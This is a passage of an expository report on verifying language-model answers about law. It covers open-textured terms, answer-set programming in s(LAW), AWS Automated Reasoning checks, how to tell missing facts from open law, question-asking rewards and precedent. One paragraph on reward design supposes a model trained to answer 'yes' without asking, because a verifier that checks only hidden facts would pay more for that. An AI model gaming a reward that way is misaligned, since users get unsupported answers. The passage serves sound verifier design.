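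Heydari and Leowald do not rely on conflicts for open-textured questions in American constitutional law either. Their encoding has five slots, one for each factor in a legal test, and the language model fills each with "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and a written reason. A developer who wanted a third verdict from Catala could use a similar input for R, run the program once with R true and once with R false, and compare the results.

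### s(LAW) and the Madrid school places

*Automated Legal Reasoning with Discretion to Act using s(LAW)* (Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, s(LAW), that represents open questions directly. It uses *answer set programming*, a kind of logic programming in which one program can have several solutions. Each solution, or *stable model*, is a consistent set of conclusions that the rules support. The underlying solver, s(CASP), also produces a justification in ordinary language for each answer.

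The example is the allocation of secondary-school places in Madrid. A student must meet one "common" requirement, such as belonging to a large family or receiving a minimum-income benefit, and one "specific" requirement, such as having a sibling at the school, living nearby or having a parent who works nearby. As an exception, students from non-bilingual schools who want to join a bilingual section must have an English certificate.

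The paper translates the law with a few patterns. Alternative requirements become separate rules with the same conclusion, while requirements that must all hold go into a single rule. For exceptions, the program uses "negation as failure", so a student gets a place if she meets the requirements and the program cannot show that an exception applies.

Indeterminate concepts need something else. "Nearby" normally means in the same educational district, but in a case of *force majeure*, such as a storm that closes a school, the authorities may send students to another district. The law does not list such cases in advance. The encoding therefore contains a pair of rules:

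> force majeure holds if "no force majeure" does not hold
>
> "no force majeure" holds if force majeure does not hold

Each rule applies only when the other doesn't, so there are two stable models, one with force majeure and one without. The same pattern represents discretion. For example, a school may add its own criterion for awarding places if the criterion serves the purpose of the law and is not unlawful, so the program generates one model in which the school applies the criterion and one in which it doesn't. The program also generates two models for a missing fact, unless the user enters evidence for or against it.

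Arias and colleagues run the program on six students, all of whom come from non-bilingual schools and want a bilingual place. Their program answers "yes" if at least one stable model gives the student a place. A verifier would have to ask the opposite question too, as in the right-hand column:

| Student | Situation | Place in some model? | Verdict after both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large family, sibling at the school, English certificate | Yes | True |
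| 2 | Same, but no English certificate | No | False |
| 3 | Large family, certificate, but no sibling and wrong district | Yes, assuming force majeure | Undetermined |
| 4 | Sibling at the school; benefit and certificate unknown | Yes, assuming she has both | Undetermined |
| 5 | Meets only the school's extra criterion for foreign students | Yes, assuming the school applies it | Undetermined |
| 6 | Meets only an extra criterion based on ethnicity | No, because the criterion is unlawful | False |

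Logic programmers use *brave* reasoning when they accept whatever holds in at least one stable model, and *cautious* reasoning when they accept only what holds in all of them. A grader that used brave reasoning would reward an unqualified "yes" for student 3, who has a place only if somebody finds force majeure. Cautious reasoning is supervaluation over stable models instead of readings.

The justifications make the output much more useful than a third value alone. For student 3, the explanation includes a line showing that the program assumed force majeure, so a developer can see which assumption the student's place depends on and could check whether a language model's answer mentions it.

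Spanish law distinguishes between students 3 and 5, although the pairs of rules treat them alike. A judge can review whether an authority applied a concept such as force majeure correctly. Where the law gives the authority discretion, the judge can check its limits but cannot replace the authority's lawful choice with another. So in a sense the law does answer student 5's case, by letting the school decide. According to Arias and colleagues, most Spanish legal scholars reject fully automated decisions where an authority has discretion. Their system is meant to check the fixed requirements and then present the lawful options to the official.

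The force majeure pattern leaves the question open for student 3 even in a year with no storm or other disaster, when any lawyer would say that the exception does not apply. To get "false", somebody has to enter that there was no force majeure, or write a rule that covers the clear cases.

### Cost and false "undetermined" verdicts

| Method | Work for each case | Verdict on the exit fee | Main source of false "undetermined" verdicts |
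|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene's tables | One pass through the formula | Undetermined | Repeated or connected open terms |
| Running every reading | One pass per reading; up to 2ⁿ for n yes-or-no terms | True | Readings that no competent lawyer would defend |
| Two solver queries | Two searches, slow in the worst case | True | The same, plus missing "only if" rules |
| Catala's errors | One pass | None: the program stops, because R has no value | Exceptions that conflict but agree on the result |
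| s(LAW), asked both ways | Two searches, each with a justification | True | Open questions that the facts already settle |

Kleene's tables require the least computation. The searches can be much harder in theory. Deciding whether an answer-set program has any stable model is NP-complete, as *XAI-LAW* notes, which means no known method is fast on every input. In practice, statutes are small by the standards of modern solvers. *XAI-LAW* took an average of 0.078 seconds to produce a written explanation over 30 test cases, though drawing a graph of the reasoning took 1.65 seconds.

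During training, the verifier can compute the verdict for each case once and store it, because the verdict depends on the case and not on the model's answer. DeepSeek-R1's 5.3 million sampled answers came in groups of 16, so they correspond to about 330,000 questions. At 0.078 seconds per question, one computer would need about seven hours, even if no question repeated. A larger encoding could be much slower, but solving time seems unlikely to stop anyone from building such a verifier.

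*XAI-LAW* uses an answer-set solver that first replaces every variable with every possible value and then searches for complete models. Arias and colleagues avoid this first step because it can make programs very large and explanations harder to follow. They use s(CASP), which starts from the question and explores only the rules that bear on it. *XAI-LAW* objects that such a solver may return an answer even when the program as a whole has no stable model. This is a serious fault in a grader, since contradictory rules should produce an error rather than a reward. A developer could use s(CASP) for its explanations and a solver like the one in *XAI-LAW* to check that the encoding is consistent.

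Kleene's tables can still settle most cases. Their "true" and "false" verdicts are safe, so a verifier could run the tables first and send only the "undetermined" cases to a solver. The solver would correct the verdict in the exit-fee case and leave case 3 undetermined. Neither step can correct a bad list of readings. If the programmer admits a reading on which a two-day repair is unreasonably slow, every method in the table that compares readings will treat whether the repair is too slow as an open question.

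## How can missing facts be told apart from open-textured law?

A solver can return "undetermined" without indicating whether the model should ask the tenant a question or refer her to a lawyer. *Building Information Modeling Using Constraint Logic Programming* (Arias, Törmä and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a building regulation. Windows must be more than 0.60 m wide, but in a "small" room they can be between 0.50 m and 0.60 m. The program counts a room under 10 m² as small and a room over 20 m² as not small, and leaves anything in between open. It returns both "small" and "big" for a 15 m² hotel room, and also for five rooms whose size nobody has entered. Measuring those five rooms might settle the question for them, but it wouldn't help with the 15 m² room, because the program already has its size.

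### Six causes of an "undetermined" verdict

| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Nobody has said whether the rent is overdue | Ask |
| Open term | 25 days may or may not be a reasonable time | Say so, or escalate |
| Conflicting rules | One exception lets the tenant leave and another forbids it | Look for a rule of priority, or escalate |
| Gap in the statute | The tenant may leave, but no section covers her deposit | Look in other statutes and case law, or escalate |
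| Ambiguous translation | "They gave notice" could refer to the landlords or the tenants | Ask what the writer meant, or fix the translation |
| Solver timeout | The search did not finish | Allow more time, or simplify the encoding |

Developers should keep cases with an ambiguous translation or a timeout out of training until they have fixed the problem, because neither is evidence about the tenant's rights. Timeouts need particular care. If the solver runs out of time while looking for a way to satisfy a claim's negation, and the programmer treats this as showing that there is none, the verifier will return "true" without having proved the claim.

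### The sorting procedure

To separate missing facts from open terms, the programmer has to label each input as a fact or a judgment predicate. The solver can't work out the labels, because the state of the rent and the reasonableness of a delay are both just variables without values. With the labels in place, the verifier can do the following:

1. List the facts that the encoding uses and the case description omits.
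2. Fill them in, in every possible way. Each way is a *completion*.
3. For each completion, run the statute under every admissible reading. The completion is *settled* if every reading gives the same answer.
4. Compare the completions.

| Completions | Diagnosis | Response |
|---|---|---|
| All settled, same answer | The case is determinate | Answer |
| All settled, different answers | Only facts are missing | Ask |
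| Some settled, some not | Facts are missing, and the law may be open | Ask first |
| None settled | The law is open | Say so, or escalate |

The tenant's rent could be overdue by any number of days, but the statute only distinguishes more than 60 days from 60 or fewer. Two completions are therefore enough:

| Case | Completion | May she leave if repairs were timely? | If they were late? | Settled? |
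|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Rent paid; proper notice; 25-day repair | Nothing to fill in | No | Yes | No |
| 4. 2 hours' notice; rent unknown | 60 days overdue or less | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. 2 hours' notice; rent unknown | More than 60 days overdue | No | No | Yes |
| 5. Proper notice; 25-day repair; rent unknown | 60 days overdue or less | No | Yes | No |
| 5. Proper notice; 25-day repair; rent unknown | More than 60 days overdue | No | No | Yes |

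In case 3 the only completion is unsettled, so the law is open. Both completions of case 4 are settled but the answers differ, so the model should ask about the rent. Case 5 has one settled and one unsettled completion, so the model should ask there too.

The procedure fills in the facts before it compares readings because the tenant can look up her rent in a minute, but nobody can look up the correct reading of "reasonable". An official who received case 5 without the rent would have to ask her for it anyway.

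The same runs can also identify conflicts and gaps in the rules. Once every fact and every judgment predicate has a value, the rules should imply either the claim or its negation. There is a gap if both are still possible, and a conflict if neither is. A conflict may depend on a missing fact. In the previous section's example of a home that the council has declared unsafe, the two exceptions conflict only if the rent is overdue, so the model should ask about the rent before it escalates.

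Each missing yes-or-no fact doubles the work. Five give 32 completions, or 64 solver queries, which is manageable. A bigger difficulty is that every case description omits something. If the encoding has an exception for leases signed under threat, case 2 becomes undetermined because the tenant has not said whether anybody threatened her, even though any lawyer could answer it. The programmer therefore has to decide for each fact whether silence means "no" or "unknown". Arias and colleagues allow either choice in s(LAW), the system for school places in Madrid. For the lease, it seems sensible to read silence about threats as "no" and silence about the rent as "unknown", since people usually mention threats but may well not mention their arrears.

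### Amazon's seven results

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a verifier with more than two verdicts. The verifier, called Automated Reasoning checks, compares a chatbot's replies with a company's written rules. It became generally available in August 2025, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025).

The checks have two steps, which AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes. Several language models independently translate the conversation into *premises*, such as "this employee has worked here for 18 months", and *claims*, such as "she is eligible for parental leave". A solver then checks the claims against the encoded rules and returns one or more of seven results. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* illustrates them mostly with questions to a human resources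 department:

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The rules and premises prove the claim | Leave requires a year's service; the reply grants it after 18 months |
| INVALID | The claim contradicts the rules | The reply grants leave after 3 months |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false, depending on something not stated | Leave also requires a form, which the reply doesn't mention |
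| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises or the rules contradict each other | The employee claims to be both full time and part time |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The translations disagree too much to continue | "Can they take leave?", with no hint of who "they" are |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The solver cannot process the input in time | A reply with hundreds of connected claims |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text has no counterpart in the encoded rules | A question about the weather |

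None of these results means that a term is open-textured. Suppose somebody encoded the lease statute with a true-or-false variable for "repair made within a reasonable time" and no rule that sets its value. The reply "You may leave" should come back as SATISFIABLE in both case 3 and case 4, with scenarios that differ about whether the repair was timely in case 3 and about the rent in case 4. For this result, AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* suggests adding the missing condition to the reply, or having a language model turn the scenarios into questions for the user. A question works well for the rent, but for the repair it would be something like "Was the repair made within a reasonable time?", and the next check would then use the tenant's opinion as a premise.

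TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS measures disagreement between the translating models, so it reflects open texture only when the models happen to disagree about the open term. If a tenant writes that a repair took 25 days, some models might record the repair as late and others as timely. But all of them might record it as late, and the solver would then approve "You may leave" as VALID.

AWS recommends more precise variable descriptions as a remedy for ambiguous translations. This is the right fix in AWS's example, where one translation records an interest rate of 5% as 5 and another records it as 0.05. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a newer feature that refines the descriptions automatically. But a more precise description of "reasonable time" could amount to a new rule, such as "late means more than 14 days", which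 would remove the ambiguity warning while leaving the law as open as before.

AWS deals with vague rules mainly by keeping them out of the encoding. Its *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* tells authors to avoid vague language and subjective criteria, and gives "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis" as an example of a poor rule. A shop can follow this advice by replacing its refund policy with a 30-day limit, but someone encoding a statute has no authority to change the law.

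Missing "only if" rules, which caused a false "undetermined" in the previous section, can also cause a misleading SATISFIABLE. AWS advises authors to write most rules in the form "if this, then that". Unless the encoding also includes a rule that nobody else gets leave, the verifier returns SATISFIABLE instead of INVALID for the reply to the employee with three months' service, and the author has to correct the encoding.

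### Finding the question that matters

Once the verifier has established that facts are missing, it has to work out which questions are worth asking. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this skill in language models. Each problem has a set of variables, some known values, constraints that link the variables, and a target. A set of unknown variables is *sufficient* if learning their values would determine the target's value. Each problem can be solved with at most one question, which the model picks from a list. In one set of logic puzzles, for example, the model gets rules such as "if Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn" and has to choose which fact about Alice to ask for.

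The best models scored over 90% on school mathematics, but only 50% on the logic puzzles and 47% on planning problems. In some of the planning problems, the missing information makes no difference, so the correct choice is "No questions needed". These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do much better. Accuracy on the logic puzzles barely changed when Li and colleagues kept only those that a model could solve with all the facts supplied, and this result may be more lasting. Applying rules and noticing which fact is missing seem to be partly separate skills, which is a reason to reward good questions directly.

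A breadth-first search to a depth of ten found the right question in 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 93.9% of the planning problems. So a verifier can compute the right question even where language models often fail to find it.

However, requiring a sufficient variable is too strict for law. In case 5, learning about the rent settles the matter only if the rent is more than 60 days overdue, so the rent is not sufficient, and neither is any other fact. A grader that required sufficiency would give no credit for the best available question. A better, looser test is whether changing a fact, while keeping the other missing facts fixed, can change the outcome between "yes", "no" and "open". The rent passes this test in case 5 because it can change the outcome from "open" to "no".

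When several facts matter, the order of the questions affects how many the user has to answer. Suppose a tenant reports only that her landlord came in and that she needed no repairs. She may leave if the notice was too short and her rent is not more than 60 days overdue. If half of such tenants had proper notice and a tenth are that far behind on rent, asking about notice first ends half the conversations after one question, while asking about rent first ends only a tenth of them there. The user answers an average of 1.5 questions in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

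Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, tested a system that uses code to decide what to ask users about their eligibility for 82 benefits and services in New York City. A language model first translates the eligibility requirements into a Python program. The system runs the program with no information about the user. Whenever the program needs a missing value, a language model asks the user for it, and the program runs again with the answer. This lets the system skip questions about facts that no longer matter. For instance, one training programme accepts young people who have been in foster care or whose household gets food assistance, so once a user says they have been in foster care, the system doesn't need to ask about food assistance.

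With GPT-4o, this system scored 55.6 on F1, which combines the share of eligible households it found with the share of its "eligible" verdicts that were right. The same model scored 35.7 when it reasoned in ordinary text, about the same as random guessing. Both versions asked around 16 questions per conversation.

Toles and colleagues removed ambiguous phrases such as "may be eligible" from the requirements, so their system did not have to deal with open terms. With the lease statute, the order of the code would matter. In case 5, a program that evaluates "(N or R) and not A" from left to right would reach "Was the repair made within a reasonable time?" before it checked the rent. If the rent came first, a tenant who was 75 days behind would get her answer without anyone having to judge the repair. So it is better to evaluate the plain facts before the judgment predicates, but even then the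 program may reach questions that don't affect the outcome. In the exit-fee example, it would still need a value for "reasonable", though the tenant owes nothing on either reading.

### Rewards for asking

The diagnosis determines which responses deserve credit:

| Response | Case 2 (determinate) | Case 3 (open) | Case 4 (fact missing) | Case 5 (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you may leave" | Credit | None | None | None |
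| Ask whether the rent is overdue | None: already stated | None: already stated | Credit | Credit |
| Ask how long a repair took | None: cannot change the answer | None: already stated | None: cannot change the answer | None: already stated |
| Say that the law is open, or escalate | None | Credit | None: a question would settle it | None until the model has asked |

If the verifier gave equal credit for every kind of abstention, training would not teach the model to tell missing facts from open-textured law. Suppose that in case 4, 8 of the 16 sampled answers are questions about the rent and 8 refer the tenant to a lawyer. With equal rewards, every answer's reward matches the group average, so its advantage is zero and GRPO favours neither response. If only the question gets credit, GRPO favours asking it.

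When the model asks for missing facts, something has to reply. Toles and colleagues used a language model to play the user, and 60 of the 61 replies they checked were faithful to the user's profile. In training, the verifier could store each case's hidden facts, supply them when the model asks, and then grade the final answer.

The verifier should check whether the facts disclosed so far support that answer, not just whether it matches the hidden facts. Suppose that 90% of tenants in case 4 are not too far behind on their rent, a correct answer earns 1, and each question deducts 0.15. If the verifier checks only the hidden facts, always answering "yes" without asking earns 0.9 on average, while asking first earns 0.85. If it also checks the disclosed facts, an unsupported "yes" earns nothing, even when the tenant turns out to have paid.

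Some penalty for asking questions is still useful, because otherwise the model could ask about everything. Toles and colleagues use one in their evaluation, though not as a training reward. They divide the F1 score by 1 + T/100, where T is the number of questions, so 20 questions reduce the score by a sixth.

The tenant may also not know the answer. Toles and colleagues report that their system cannot recover from "I don't know", because the program cannot continue without a value. A model could instead give a conditional answer, such as "You may leave if your rent is no more than 60 days overdue." AWS's translation step can treat a condition in the reply as a premise, so a similar verifier could find the conditional answer valid.

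The grader also has to identify which fact a question is about. *QuestBench* avoids this problem by using multiple choice. If the model writes its own questions, "Are you up to date with your landlord?" might refer to rent or to paperwork, and the step that translates the question into a variable can make mistakes.

### Was the driver careless?

Sorting inputs into facts and judgments is harder when one question involves both. Whether a driver was careless, for example, depends on what he did and on how much care the law expects. In American negligence trials, a jury usually decides both. If the jurors find the driver careless, their verdict may not show whether they disbelieved him about his speed or believed him and thought it too fast. Such verdicts are therefore poor training labels for either question.

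A programmer can break the question into smaller ones. One test is whether better evidence could settle each of them. A good enough camera would show whether the driver was texting and how fast he was going, so these are questions of fact. Whether 28 miles per hour was too fast for that street in the rain would still be a matter of judgment. The encoding can include rules for the clear cases, as the hotel example does for very small and very large rooms, and leave the rest to a judgment predicate.

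Suppose the description gives the driver's speed and the weather but not whether he was texting. If he was, every admissible reading counts him as careless. If he wasn't, lawyers could disagree about whether his speed was careless. The missing fact could therefore settle the case, so the model should ask whether he was texting, not whether he was careless. If the encoding had a single input called "driver was careless", a system like the one in New York would ask the user whether he was careless and treat the reply as a fact.

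Even a careful breakdown will leave some facts out. In their paper on s(LAW), Arias and colleagues summarise a classification of legal decisions by Schild and Zeleznikow. A rule-based program can decide whether a driver should lose his licence for exceeding a blood-alcohol limit, because all the relevant issues are known in advance. When the question is whether he drove dangerously, only some of the issues are known in advance. He might have fainted or swerved to avoid a child, and no programmer can list every such circumstance.

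The sorting procedure can only fill in the facts on its list. For a standard such as carelessness, "none settled" therefore means that no listed fact would settle the case, though an unlisted fact might. A model that asks whether the driver fainted could be asking what a good lawyer would ask, but the verifier has no variable for fainting and would give the question no credit. Leaving such questions ungraded, or passing them to a human grader, would be safer than counting them as irrelevant.

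## Which parts of a statute can be encoded, and who draws the line?

The *encodable core* of a statute is the part for which an encoding can return true or false with good warrant. It includes provisions with precise terms, such as the lease statute's conditions on notice and rent, and also the clear cases under vague provisions, such as "within a reasonable time". If a landlord fixed a dripping tap the day after the tenant reported it, no competent lawyer would call the repair late, and none would call it timely if he took three years. A program can decide both cases, though not the 25-day repair, so leaving every question about reasonable time to a human would give up too much.

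### Three zones

To encode the clear cases of a vague term, a programmer can write a sufficient condition for "yes", a sufficient condition for "no", and nothing for the cases in between. A condition is sufficient if it settles the answer by itself. For repairs, the encoding might be:

> late if the repair took more than three years
>
> timely if the repair took no more than one day and the fault was not dangerous
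>
> otherwise open

The second line mentions danger because a day may be too long to leave a gas leak.

The hotel program by Arias and colleagues has the same structure, with its limits at 10 m² and 20 m². Since the building rule only relaxes the minimum window width for small rooms, the gap affects only some windows:

| Window width | 8 m² room | 15 m² room | 25 m² room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 m | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
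| 0.55 m | Complies | Undetermined | Breaks the rule |
| 0.65 m | Complies | Complies | Complies |

An inspector has to judge whether the 15 m² room is small only if its window is between 0.50 m and 0.60 m wide.

The rule, as Arias and colleagues quote it, uses the word "small" without giving a size, so the programmers chose the figures of 10 and 20 m² themselves. These limits don't have to be exact. If everyone agrees that rooms under 12 m² are small, a limit of 10 m² produces no wrong answers. It only leaves some clear cases, the rooms between 10 and 12 m², in the gap between the two limits.

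The gap between the limits can therefore contain clear cases as well as open ones. With limits of one day and three years, the encoding returns "open" for a two-year repair, though any lawyer would call it late. So a developer who wants to reward abstention needs separate evidence that competent lawyers could disagree about the case.

### Lists of vague words

The easiest way to look for open texture is to search a statute for words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate", but a short list can miss many vague terms. *Automatic Detection of Vague Words and Sentences in Privacy Policies* (2018) used 40 cue words to select sentences from privacy policies, and human annotators then found 1,124 different vague terms in those sentences. A list also produces false positives, because a cue word isn't always vague. For example, a statute might refer to a "reasonable rent" and then define it as a fixed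 sum.

People who mark open-textured words by hand don't agree very well either. In *The challenge of open-texture in law*, Guitton, Tamo-Larrieux and colleagues asked 20 law students, working in pairs, to mark such words in four European legal texts, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When partners marked the words separately, their average agreement was 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.70 after each student reviewed their partner's list, though some of that increase may be because students were willing to accept suggestions.

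The share of clauses flagged depends heavily on the choice of list. A list of the 106 words that both partners had marked independently flagged 48% of the GDPR's clauses. A list of all 761 words that any student had marked would have flagged 74.8%. Across all four texts, the final list flagged 65.9% of clauses, but Guitton and colleagues had picked these texts because they expected to find many open terms. Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, have since proposed that language models could do the marking.

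Even a perfect list would only identify provisions, and most cases under a vague provision may be clear. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs*, studied 16 vague concepts in 14 articles of Chinese law. One was "dwelling", which matters because the law usually punishes theft in a dwelling more severely than ordinary theft. Only 24.9% of the judgments that cited these articles involved the vague concept. For example, a court can sentence someone for stealing a bicycle from the street without deciding what counts as a dwelling. A developer who excluded all 14 articles would lose many cases that an encoding might handle.

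### Disagreement among lawyers

A more direct method is to give several lawyers the same case and see whether they disagree. *AGB-DE* (2024), a collection of clauses from German consumer contracts, gives some evidence that this method finds open texture. In the first round, the expert annotators agreed on the legal assessment of 76% of the clauses. All their disagreements concerned the interpretation of laws or court rulings, not the meaning of the clause, and many involved vague legal terms.

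But lawyers can disagree for other reasons. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026), two legally trained annotators read 1,015 passages from French court decisions, each paired with an article of the Civil Code, and judged whether the court had applied the article without naming it. They agreed on 66.6% of the pairs (kappa 0.33), and a third annotator resolved the other 339. About two-thirds of the best system's false positives were on these disputed pairs, and all ten models in the study showed a similar concentration of errors.

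These disputes are only indirect evidence of open texture, because the annotators were judging what a court had done, not what the law allowed. One annotator also seems to have been stricter, answering "yes" for 50% of the pairs, compared with 67% for the other. According to the third annotator, 43.4% of the disputed passages only described facts or a party's claims. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) lists incomplete information and flaws in the text, as well as genuine ambiguity, as possible causes of disagreement about the reasons for court outcomes.

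Lawyers can also agree on a case that is still open to dispute. Two lawyers may both think that 25 days was too long for a repair, but accept that a court could reasonably decide otherwise. If the developer asks only for their own answers, the case will look settled. It would be better to give them the full facts and also ask, "Could a competent colleague defend the opposite answer?"

### Disagreement among machine translations

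Lawyers are expensive, so a developer might look for disagreement among machines instead. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, tested a way of doing this on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. A language model translated each requirement into logic five times, with enough randomness for the translations to differ. A solver then compared every pair of translations by asking two questions:

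1. Is there a situation that satisfies translation A but not translation B?
2. Is there a situation that satisfies translation B but not translation A?

If both answers are no, the translations are equivalent. Otherwise the solver returns a situation in which they give different results. If one translation of the lease statute said "more than 60 days overdue" and another said "at least 60 days overdue", the solver would return a tenant whose rent is exactly 60 days overdue.

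The method flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. In one typical problem, a requirement set an air-detection limit for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the next set a different limit for "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. The language model rewrote the 12 requirements until all the translations of each one agreed. Hall and Eiers report 14 different translations for one of the original requirements, which five samples could not have produced. Their counts for individual requirements may therefore be unreliable.

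The method is good at finding unclear endpoints and sentence structure, but it can easily miss evaluative words. One flagged requirement was that the machine must bypass the dialyzer if the concentration of the dialysing fluid is "incorrect". The rewritten version explained what bypassing involves but kept "incorrect", and the translations then agreed. Translations can agree about a vague word just because they all turn it into the same true-or-false variable. Five translations of the lease statute would match if each had a variable called "repair was late", even if it is unclear when a repair counts as late.

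Samples from a single model may also share its biases. Hall and Eiers note that a model can resolve an ambiguity by choosing the reading that was most common in its training data. If it does so every time, the solver will find no disagreement among the samples.

### Disagreement over concrete cases

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure ambiguity by asking people to apply a rule to particular cases. Each rater says whether the rule permits the case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A rater who says that the rule permits the case and doesn't prohibit it counts as 1. The opposite answers count as 0, and a rater who answers "no" to both questions counts as ½. If $\bar{x}$ is the average over all raters, the disagreement score for the case is

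$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1 - \bar{x})$$

The score is 0 if the raters all give the same definite answer. It is 1 if they are evenly divided or if every rater is at ½, so it does not distinguish a divided panel from an undecided one. The ambiguity of the rule is its average score over all the cases.

Suppose 30 lawyers used this method to judge whether a repair was late, with these invented results:

| Delay | Lawyers who call it late | Disagreement score |
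|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0 |
| 10 days | 3 | 0.36 |
| 25 days | 15 | 1 |
| 90 days | 27 | 0.36 |
| 3 years | 30 | 0 |

The average is 0.34, but the separate scores are more useful to someone building a verifier because they show which cases are open. The average also depends on the choice of cases. If all five delays had been between 20 and 30 days, it would have been close to 1. Dong and colleagues therefore warn that scores are comparable only between rules that the same kind of raters have applied to the same cases. The formula also sets no threshold for calling a case open, so someone still has to decide whether three dissenting lawyers out of 30 make a 10-day repair an open case.

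Dong and colleagues tried the measure on 20 university speech policies and 20 real campus controversies. For each policy they recruited 30 American adults, split equally among Republicans, Independents and Democrats. They then had language models simulate these raters. The simulated and human scores ranked the policies in moderately similar orders, with a correlation of 0.48. A measure based on how concrete the words were correlated little with the human scores, and asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was did only somewhat better.

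The team also built a set of 20 policies whose apparent clarity did not match how much disagreement they actually produced. The simulated raters correctly identified the ten policies that should produce consensus, while the direct ratings ranked the policies in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Because the set was designed to defeat direct ratings, it shows that they can fail badly but not how often they do.

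A correlation of 0.48 is too weak for simulated raters to replace lawyers, and models' answers can also depend on how a question is worded. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models on 138 insurance scenarios, with nine wordings of each question. Slight changes, such as asking "no or yes?" instead of "yes or no?", could lead to very different conclusions. The models' answers were at best moderately correlated with those of human participants. Newer models may be steadier, but a developer should still check whether a simulated panel's disagreement comes from the law or from the wording of the prompt.

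The human raters in both studies were members of the public. Their opinions are relevant when a court wants to know the ordinary meaning of a word, but the raters may not know the case law that has settled a legal term. To find open cases for training, it seems best to use word lists and simulated raters to pick candidates, then ask lawyers about those.

### How precedent moves the line

Court decisions can turn open cases into settled ones. Heydari and Leowald explain this with an account by the philosopher John Horty, who builds on a proposal by Grant Lamond. On Horty's account, a court is bound by how earlier decisions ranked the reasons on each side, and a legal term doesn't need a settled core of meaning.

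Suppose a court holds that a moped is a vehicle under the rule that bans vehicles from the park. It reasons that the moped has a motor and can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians, and that this outweighs its recreational use. Danger now ranks above recreation, with these results for later cases:

| Object | Relevant reasons | Must a court call it a vehicle? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorised scooter | Dangerous speed; recreational use | Yes | True |
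| Child's tricycle | Recreational use only | No, it must not | False |
| Ambulance | Emergency function, which no court has weighed | It may decide either way | Undetermined |

The scooter case is settled because the reason that won in the moped case is also present here, and the earlier court already considered every opposing reason. When a court decides the ambulance case, its decision will add to the ranking and settle some later cases too.

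In a three-zone encoding, each ruling can supply a new sufficient condition. Suppose a court holds that 40 days was too long to leave a tenant without heating, even though the landlord had trouble finding a plumber. The programmer can now mark a 50-day delay as late if the other facts are the same. The ruling doesn't settle a 25-day delay, or a 40-day delay in fixing a cupboard door. It also doesn't settle a case where the landlord spent those 40 days in hospital, because the court didn't weigh that reason.

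Luo and colleagues tried to automate part of this work. Their system searches Chinese judgments for passages that explain why a vague concept does or does not apply, and a language model summarises the reasons. In the judgments it found, the concept applied more than ten times as often as it did not. They suggest this is because prosecutors mainly bring cases with strong evidence. To get a more balanced set, they used only a sample of the positive cases. Otherwise, a programmer would find many examples of what counts as a dwelling and few of what doesn't.

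### Does most law become verifiable?

Heydari and Leowald argue that the open area shrinks as rulings accumulate, and that in mature legal systems most legal reasoning already falls within the verifiable part. Their example is whether growing marijuana for personal medical use is "economic in nature" under American constitutional law. The phrase is vague, but the Supreme Court answered the question in *Gonzales v. Raich*, and later courts must follow that ruling. They support the general claim with argument and examples but do not count cases.

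The claim is plausible for questions that come up repeatedly in similar form, but a settled answer can still change. Heydari and Leowald mention a dispute about whether a dredge was a "vessel". An earlier decision had held that a similar construction platform was not one, and the court of appeals treated the matter as settled. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the dredge was a vessel. A verifier built on the earlier ruling would have rewarded the wrong answer.

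A court decision on another subject can also give lawyers a reason to reopen a question. Guitton and colleagues describe a Texas driver, 34 weeks pregnant, ticketed for using a lane reserved for cars with at least two passengers. She argued that her unborn child counted because the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Before that decision, a programmer might well have encoded the passenger rule as a simple count.

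Lawyers can also *distinguish* a precedent by arguing that it doesn't govern the new case because of a relevant difference. In Horty's terms, they look for a reason that the earlier court did not weigh. If someone rides a motorised scooter through the park because she can't walk far, her lawyer can point out that the court in the moped case never considered disability. An encoding that lists only danger and recreation would return "true" for her, as it would for any other rider. Heydari and Leowald accept that their claim depends on encodings detailed enough to capture most of the facts that arise in practice. Until encodings are that detailed, they write, much nontrivial reasoning will remain open-textured.

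The claim is weakest for standards that legislators leave open on purpose. Dong and colleagues say legislators do this so that the law can adapt to new technology, judges and agencies have room to deal with varied cases, and politicians can agree on a goal while postponing arguments about the details. Guitton and colleagues add that open wording makes laws cheaper to write. If legislators chose "reasonable time" so that courts could weigh the circumstances of each repair, a hundred rulings may not produce a general rule.

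Heydari and Leowald quote Hart's remark that determinate rules guide much of legal life. But in the same sentence Hart contrasts these rules with variable standards, which call for "a fresh judgment from case to case". His remark therefore supports their claim about rules more than their claim about standards.

Vague wording may not help people compromise. Dong and colleagues found that more ambiguous statements did not win broader support from opposing groups in online discussions of ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria. Legislators bargaining over a bill may behave differently.

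### Who draws the line?

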